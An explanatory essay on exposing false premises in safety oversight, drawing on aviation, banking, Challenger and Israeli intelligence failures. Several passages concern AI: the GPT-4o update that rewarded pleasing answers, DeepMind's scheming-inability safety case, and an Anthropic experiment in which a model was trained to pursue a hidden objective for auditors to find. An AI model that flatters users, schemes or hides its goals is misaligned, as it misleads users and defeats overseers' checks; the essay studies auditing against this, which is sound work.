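The argument over iterative deployment is partly about how much developers can learn from failure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the term because it had given people licence to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the approach had been "a massive success", and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment was how the company would have found out. The GPT-4o update partly supports roon's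 view, because public use exposed in days what OpenAI's tests had missed. But Brundage objected to releasing products with flaws that developers already know about, which teaches them little. People in aviation learned from crashes because they could study the wreckage and fix the next aircraft. Robinson most fears an irreversible loss of control, after which there might be no chance to fix anything.

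Robinson wants to look beyond specific rules to culture, and thezvi goes further, arguing that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. Earlier cases support them. Boeing broke no rule by not disclosing the slow pilot response, and according to Vaughan, NASA followed its own rules before Challenger. But outsiders can check much more easily whether a company followed a rule than whether it has a good culture, and after an accident almost any failure can look like a cultural one. Robinson's claim about hiring is useful because outsiders could check it if OpenAI let them see who works on safety. He does not reject regulation, and told NPR that the government could make redundancy an expectation.

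Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that it makes little difference to policy whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or the teams are merely reckless. That is reasonable for deciding whether to regulate AI strictly, but the difference matters a great deal when a regulator decides what inspectors should do. As on the bridge, checking work against the procedures catches carelessness but not a false belief on which the procedures are based.

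### Could a reviewer have named the premise?

To separate these explanations in a particular case, it helps to ask whether a competent reviewer could have named the false premise and given a good reason to doubt it, using only what people knew or could have found out before the accident. The reviewer needs a reason because anyone can list assumptions endlessly. Restricting the evidence to what was available before the accident limits the influence of hindsight.

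| Case | Reason for doubt before the harm | Could a reviewer have named the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha, when Boeing designed the 737 | Little evidence that small cracks could join so quickly | Probably not |
| Aloha, in 1987 | Early 737s had poor bonding, but the test fuselage did not | Probably, at least that the tests were unrepresentative |
| Nimrod safety case | Fuel could reach a hot duct, and the hazard list was unfinished | Yes |
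| 787 battery | One nail test, run in mild conditions without the grounding wire | Yes |
| 737 MAX | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond | Yes, if Boeing had shared the result |
| SVB's deposits | Depositors could earn more elsewhere as interest rates rose | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Training and the user trial both rewarded answers that users liked | Probably |

These answers come from looking back at known failures, so they probably make the premises seem easier to spot than they were. A fairer test would give reviewers the original files, mixed with files from similar projects that went well, without telling them how any of the projects turned out. If the reviewers questioned the premise that led to the failure but also questioned dozens of harmless ones, their warning would be much less useful than it appears in the table.

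A "yes" in the table also doesn't mean anyone was careless. On the Nimrod, people failed to do work their own process required. But the FAA's guidance on the MAX allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond promptly, so an inspector could have found every form in order. Haddon-Cave's explanation fits the Nimrod much better than that part of the MAX's certification. Downer's fits the original design of the 737, but it can't excuse the MAX, because Boeing already had a reason to doubt the assumption and the procedure didn't require anyone to act on it.

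## What exposes a wrong model before it does harm?

People recommend several practices for exposing a false premise early. One is to decide in advance which results would call it into question. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS in four seconds. When a test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator, no rule required anyone to reconsider that assumption, though Boeing could have written one before the test. Researchers have tested few of these practices thoroughly, and Israel already had one of them in place when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

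### Deciding in advance what would refute a premise

A premise register is a list of the assumptions that a safety conclusion depends on. Beside each one, the overseers write an observation that would count against it and what they will do if they see it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a similar method called assumption-based planning, in which planners choose "signposts" that would show that an assumption was failing. Boeing and the FAA could have written a register like this for the 787's battery:

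| Premise | Observation that would count against it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating in one cell will not spread | It spreads in any test run at the maximum temperature, or with the battery case grounded as on the aircraft | Treat every venting as a possible fire, and redesign the battery |
| A cell vents less than once in 10 million flight hours | Any venting in the fleet's first 500,000 hours | Stop flights until engineers have a new estimate |
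| Factory scans reveal defects | The scanner misses debris that someone put in a cell on purpose | Stop counting the scans as a safeguard |

If the venting estimate was right, the chance of any venting in the first 500,000 hours was about 5%, so an early venting would make the estimate hard to believe without disproving it. This trigger would have gained only nine days, because regulators grounded the aircraft after the second failure. The trigger in the first row could have gained years, since a battery tested hot or with its case grounded would probably have failed before the 787 carried a passenger. The engineers only had to commit to a test in realistic conditions, and to a consequence if it went badly, which they could have done without foreseeing how current would arc through the case.

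There is little direct evidence that registers prevent accidents, but medicine offers a rough comparison. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only two of 25 later trials reported a benefit. Other things also changed over those years, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously emphasised whichever outcome looked best. Overseers can be just as selective if they wait for a result before deciding what counts as a failure.

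A written limit doesn't help if its owner can change it. Silicon Valley Bank had limits, and when it breached them it changed the assumptions. A register therefore needs a rule that only someone outside the project can change a trigger. People can also fill the register with doubts that are easy to dismiss, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating". Its remedy is to record why someone raised or dismissed a doubt, and which assumption they relied on, so that reviewers know when to reopen the question. At AISI, such a record could have linked permission for internet access to the AI abilities that testers had in mind when they granted it.

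The larger weakness is that nobody can record an assumption they haven't noticed. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, ask what assumptions engineers' knowledge of safety rests on. One subject they say still needs research is how to recognise that a system in operation has violated its designers' assumptions.

### Attacking the argument

Some premises are hard to notice because an argument relies on them without stating them. To expose them, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose in *Assurance 2.0* that each step in a safety case be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the supporting points are true, the conclusion must be true as well. In the bridge example, "the bridge is safe" follows from "there is no rust" only if nothing but rust could bring the bridge down. Once the managers have to write that claim down and find evidence for it, an engineer can challenge it. If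 a team can't yet close a gap, it inserts a claim marking that something is missing, so that nobody forgets it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want people to ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) ÷ (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

where E is the evidence and C the claim. A clean rust report is equally likely whether the welds are whole or cracked, so it scores zero. A pass scores about 0.82 if the check has 90% detection power and never rejects a safe system. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers. They cite an examination of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument, which found that all of them could give implausible results.

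In one example, a report states that a system passed a certain number of tests. That could be true of almost any system if the testers ignored the failures, so the report has to state that the system passed that many in a row and failed no others. The crew of Deepwater Horizon relied on one pass after three failures, and would have had to write something plainly untrue to make that claim.

The method sorts specific doubts, or defeaters, into two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the missing grounding wire in the 787's nail test. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a safety case is incomplete until its writers have refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. A separate team can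 also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, which is easier in one way because a single strong defeater is enough.

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case used this method. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. They then wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's reliance on evaluations, on human oversight, and on testing the product without examining the organisation behind it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that weighing the evidence formally made the reviewers think harder, but that the results were "not directly useful".

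The review found a serious gap, so the method can work. But nobody gave the same safety case to a second team using a different method, and the six experienced reviewers might have thought of CrowdStrike anyway. One of them, Bloomfield, had also helped to invent the method.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks it is a mistake to certify a system on the strength of a safety case, an argument that the system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, the slides for a talk, she writes that people can always find such an argument, even if the system is dangerous. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and read ambiguous evidence that way. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

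Leveson prefers her own technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what information the controllers receive, then ask how each control action could cause harm. The underlying theory is that accidents happen when a controller's model of a process doesn't match the process. She reports that an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment were delayed for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them. This is impressive, but it is the inventor's own account, and a long list of scenarios doesn't show how many were realistic.

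Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, concede much of her argument in *Safety Cases* (2020). They reject some common objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the evidence for safety cases is poor. They point out that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Hobbs is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), and cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of the bias.

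The dispute is then about whether the alternatives avoid the bias. Leveson argued in *NYTimes* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that people who have to follow a specified process avoid the bias because they don't choose what to tell the regulator. An engineer on the same list replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he saw no systematic bias.

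Leveson is right about the incentive to argue for safety, but the claim about fixed processes goes too far. The weekly rust inspection was a fixed process, and Boeing's certification of the MAX followed rules and guidance that allowed the false assumption about pilots. A fixed process protects people from choosing convenient evidence, but its designers have already decided what to check. This is less of a problem with STPA because analysts must ask what could go wrong, though they still draw the diagram from their own beliefs about the system.

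The two approaches can also be combined. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's complaints echo those of Haddon-Cave, who wanted safety case writers to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The DeepMind reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

### Planting faults

These methods don't measure how good an organisation's reviewers are. To measure that, the organisation can plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener either reports it or misses it, and then learns that it was a test. The researchers who slipped known cancers into radiologists' normal workload measured detection in much the same way.

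A safety team can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the team plants 20 faults in the documents for a new system, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. If reviewers catch real faults at the same 75% rate, the documents had about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. The estimate is rough, because finding 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real faults.

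The estimate can also be wrong in a way that planting more faults won't correct. Suppose the documents contain another 10 faults of a kind that none of the reviewers can recognise. The reviewers will still find 30 and still estimate that 10 are left, when the true number is 20. The person who plants the faults may have the same blind spot. The road authority would have planted rusty joints, found that its inspector spotted nearly all of them, and trusted her clean reports even more.

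Software engineers often check their tests by adding small deliberate errors to a program and seeing whether the tests catch them. René Just and colleagues (2014) compared such errors with 357 real faults from open-source programs and found that about 27% of the real faults had no counterpart among the commonly used artificial ones. The proportion is probably higher for mistaken beliefs about a new kind of system, which is less well understood than computer code.

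Planted faults may also test only part of a check. A projected image shows whether a screener can read an X-ray, but not whether a passenger could carry a weapon past the whole checkpoint. Testing the whole checkpoint requires someone to try to get a weapon through it. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake explosives and banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

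AI developers have begun to plant faults in models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The experiment is useful evidence about how much access an auditor needs, but the teams knew there was something to find. Radiologists and volunteers searching for tools did worse when targets were rare, so auditors who expect nearly every model to be sound would probably do worse too.

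Planting a false premise would be the most valuable way to test a review of premises, though it is harder than planting a wrong number. Reviewers could receive a batch of sound safety cases that also includes an old one, with the names changed, whose central assumption later proved false.

### Appointing a dissenter

If nobody in a group doubts the premise, its leaders can order someone to argue against it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant preferred a low sum and learned that two other people did too. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants knew that the high sum was the third person's real opinion, while others knew that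 the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. The arguments were the same in both cases, and the researchers had written them in advance.

When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, the assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, had mainly prompted them to think of more support for their original view. In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) counted and rated the solutions people produced. A real dissenter did better than a devil's advocate, whether or not people knew the advocate's true opinion. Other researchers studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop a group from looking only for evidence that supported its preference.

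An assigned dissenter can be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared 25 groups working on a complicated plan. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, another formal way of introducing dissent. Both kinds of dissent were artificial, so the result doesn't conflict with Nemeth's.

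Real dissent is stronger than a devil's advocate's, probably because the objection is itself evidence. A colleague who usually agrees would have been less likely to object if the plan were sound, while a devil's advocate objects either way. Listeners can learn something from his arguments but nothing from the fact that he is making them, and it is easy to dismiss the arguments as well.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this exercise, which lets everyone criticise the plan at once without being disloyal, because the instructions say it failed. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened than when told it might happen. They counted the reasons but didn't check whether they were correct, so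 their work doesn't show that the technique makes predictions 30% more accurate, as people often claim. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lowering confidence often helps, but it helps much less if confidence falls equally for good and bad plans.

### Israel in 1973 and 2023

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its army by surprise. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed much of the surprise on what became known as "the conception", military intelligence's belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Officers saw troops massing on both fronts but interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise.

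After the 1973 attack, Israeli military intelligence created a small department to argue against its own assessments. The department was nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

The Israeli military's own investigation found another false premise. The military had wrongly assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing" for a major war, according to the investigation's summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officials thought Hamas mainly wanted to govern Gaza, and Hamas used deception to encourage that belief.

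Before the October 7 attack, Israeli units held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", according to an expert committee appointed by the head of the army and quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. Israel had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". Israel National News reports that the committee listed the failure to engage with that plan among the causes of the failures. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a reserve general who investigated the failures, also blames reliance on technology.

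Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officials found a plausible explanation for each sign that night, usually that something similar had happened before. One sign was the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, counted 45 over about a day and a half, but its agents discounted them because a similar number had been activated a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). That was a fair reason to treat the SIM cards as weak evidence, but not to ignore them once other signs appeared on the same night. The crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake when they explained away their four readings one by one.

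Israel also had authentic dissent. A non-commissioned officer known as V, in the signals intelligence service Unit 8200, warned senior officers shortly before the attack that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me," according to the US-based Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

The attack alone isn't enough to conclude that devil's advocates don't work, because it doesn't show whether the department failed to object or whether nobody acted on its objections, or how many mistakes it had prevented since 1973. But V's experience suggests that more dissent would not have been enough. American bank regulators' idea of effective challenge requires critics to have the influence to get a model changed, and V did not have it. No one had agreed beforehand that, for example, evidence of Hamas rehearsing the plan would automatically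 lead to more troops on the border.

These findings come mostly from an army investigating itself. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government has resisted a state commission of inquiry, which he says would be biased. Critics warn that delay makes lost evidence and confused testimony more likely, according to Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026). The army might prefer to blame a mistaken belief that everyone shared rather than particular commanders' decisions. On October 4, 2026, the army's chief gave V a certificate for "intellectual courage", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

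### Bringing in outsiders

An outsider may doubt what everyone inside an organisation takes for granted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the leading AI developers. It defines four levels of assurance, from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where they could rule out significant deception. It recommends the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and acknowledges that nobody can yet carry out the upper two.

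These levels mainly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company. An auditor with access to Boeing's files could have found the slow pilot response on the 737 MAX. Access would have helped less with the 787's battery, where an auditor could have confirmed that GS Yuasa ran the nail test and reported it honestly. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors choose their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's, and that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. If auditors apply that rule strictly, it works as a premise register enforced by someone outside the company.

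The proposal lists several of its own risks, including that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and that auditors may hesitate to offend the companies that pay them. It therefore calls for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that audits the auditors. Some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted it. There is no record yet of what such audits find or miss.

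The benefit depends heavily on whether the outsider holds the same premise. In the earlier example of four approvals, the system had a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an outside reviewer would detect a dangerous system 90% of the time if she doubts the premise, and never if she accepts it. If there is a 90% chance that she accepts it, her approval lowers the risk only to 4.6%. The risk falls to about 1% if the chance that she accepts it is 10%.

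Outsiders are more likely to accept the premise if they trained in the same field, start from the company's list of dangers, or use the same contractor, as three AI developers did with Irregular. Having a separate employer and signing a declaration of independence don't change that. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and which parts of the argument are weakest, before they read the developer's answers. An organisation could also ask a candidate for the job to list the ways the system might fail. If her list matches the organisation's own, her approval may add little assurance.

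A reviewer's doubts are of little use if the decision-maker can't follow them. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers should have to show that they understand what they are approving. The researchers worry that developers are hurrying, and that AI models can now produce coherent safety documents that nobody has understood. A decision-maker would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to predict outcomes, challenge it and revise it. She would also have to list what she doesn't understand and state whether it matters.

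Every system model leaves things out, so the proposal sensibly treats a simplification as acceptable if it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Belief in the nail test might have been true enough for a battery in a warehouse.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on an argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They found that the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they worked. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone. It is therefore unclear whether the tests would distinguish people who understand a system from people who only talk about it well.

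Such tests would have revealed that Michael Teal didn't know the more powerful MCAS relied on one sensor when he approved it. They would be less likely to expose a false premise that everyone shares. The bridge managers, for example, could have explained their theory of rust perfectly. Asking them for predictions would have revealed more, especially about something the theory didn't cover, such as how the welds would look under an ultrasonic scanner.

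### Margins and the ability to stop

All of these practices depend on somebody finding the error. A safety margin can help even if nobody does. The 787's new battery enclosure protected the aircraft when a cell vented in January 2014, although investigators had never established what caused the earlier short circuits. Regulators also allowed for errors they couldn't identify when they made banks hold at least three times the capital implied by their risk models.

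Overseers can also stop a system without knowing why it is failing. AISI's staff did not know why data was leaving their test system, but they could shut down every run within an hour. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash without knowing exactly why the pilots had struggled.

A safety margin helps only if it protects against the failure that occurs. Thicker steel would have allowed for more rust on the bridge, but it might not have stopped cracks in the welds. People also use up margins. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had described an O-ring that burned a third of the way through as having a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, objected that the designers had not expected the ring to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Drivers may do something similar. Holloway and Johnson mention that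 some researchers argue drivers with anti-lock brakes brake later and harder because they feel protected.

Margins cost money even if nothing goes wrong. The head of Israel's army now wants wider "security margins", which in his view means a larger army. Triggers cost money when they raise false alarms. If a register has 20 independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

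Even a good check gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one system in 100 is dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Of 10,000 systems, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so about 15% of the alarms are real. Stopping after every alarm is still worthwhile if the loss from each stop is less than about 15% of the harm a dangerous system would do. That condition is easily met for an aircraft full of passengers, but it may not be for a minor fault in a chatbot.

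The calculation assumes that people keep responding. In the spring of 1973, Israel's army saw signs that Egypt was preparing for war and raised its readiness at considerable expense. Military intelligence had judged war unlikely, and no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, the officers who had been right in the spring had more authority than before, and they again advised that war was unlikely.
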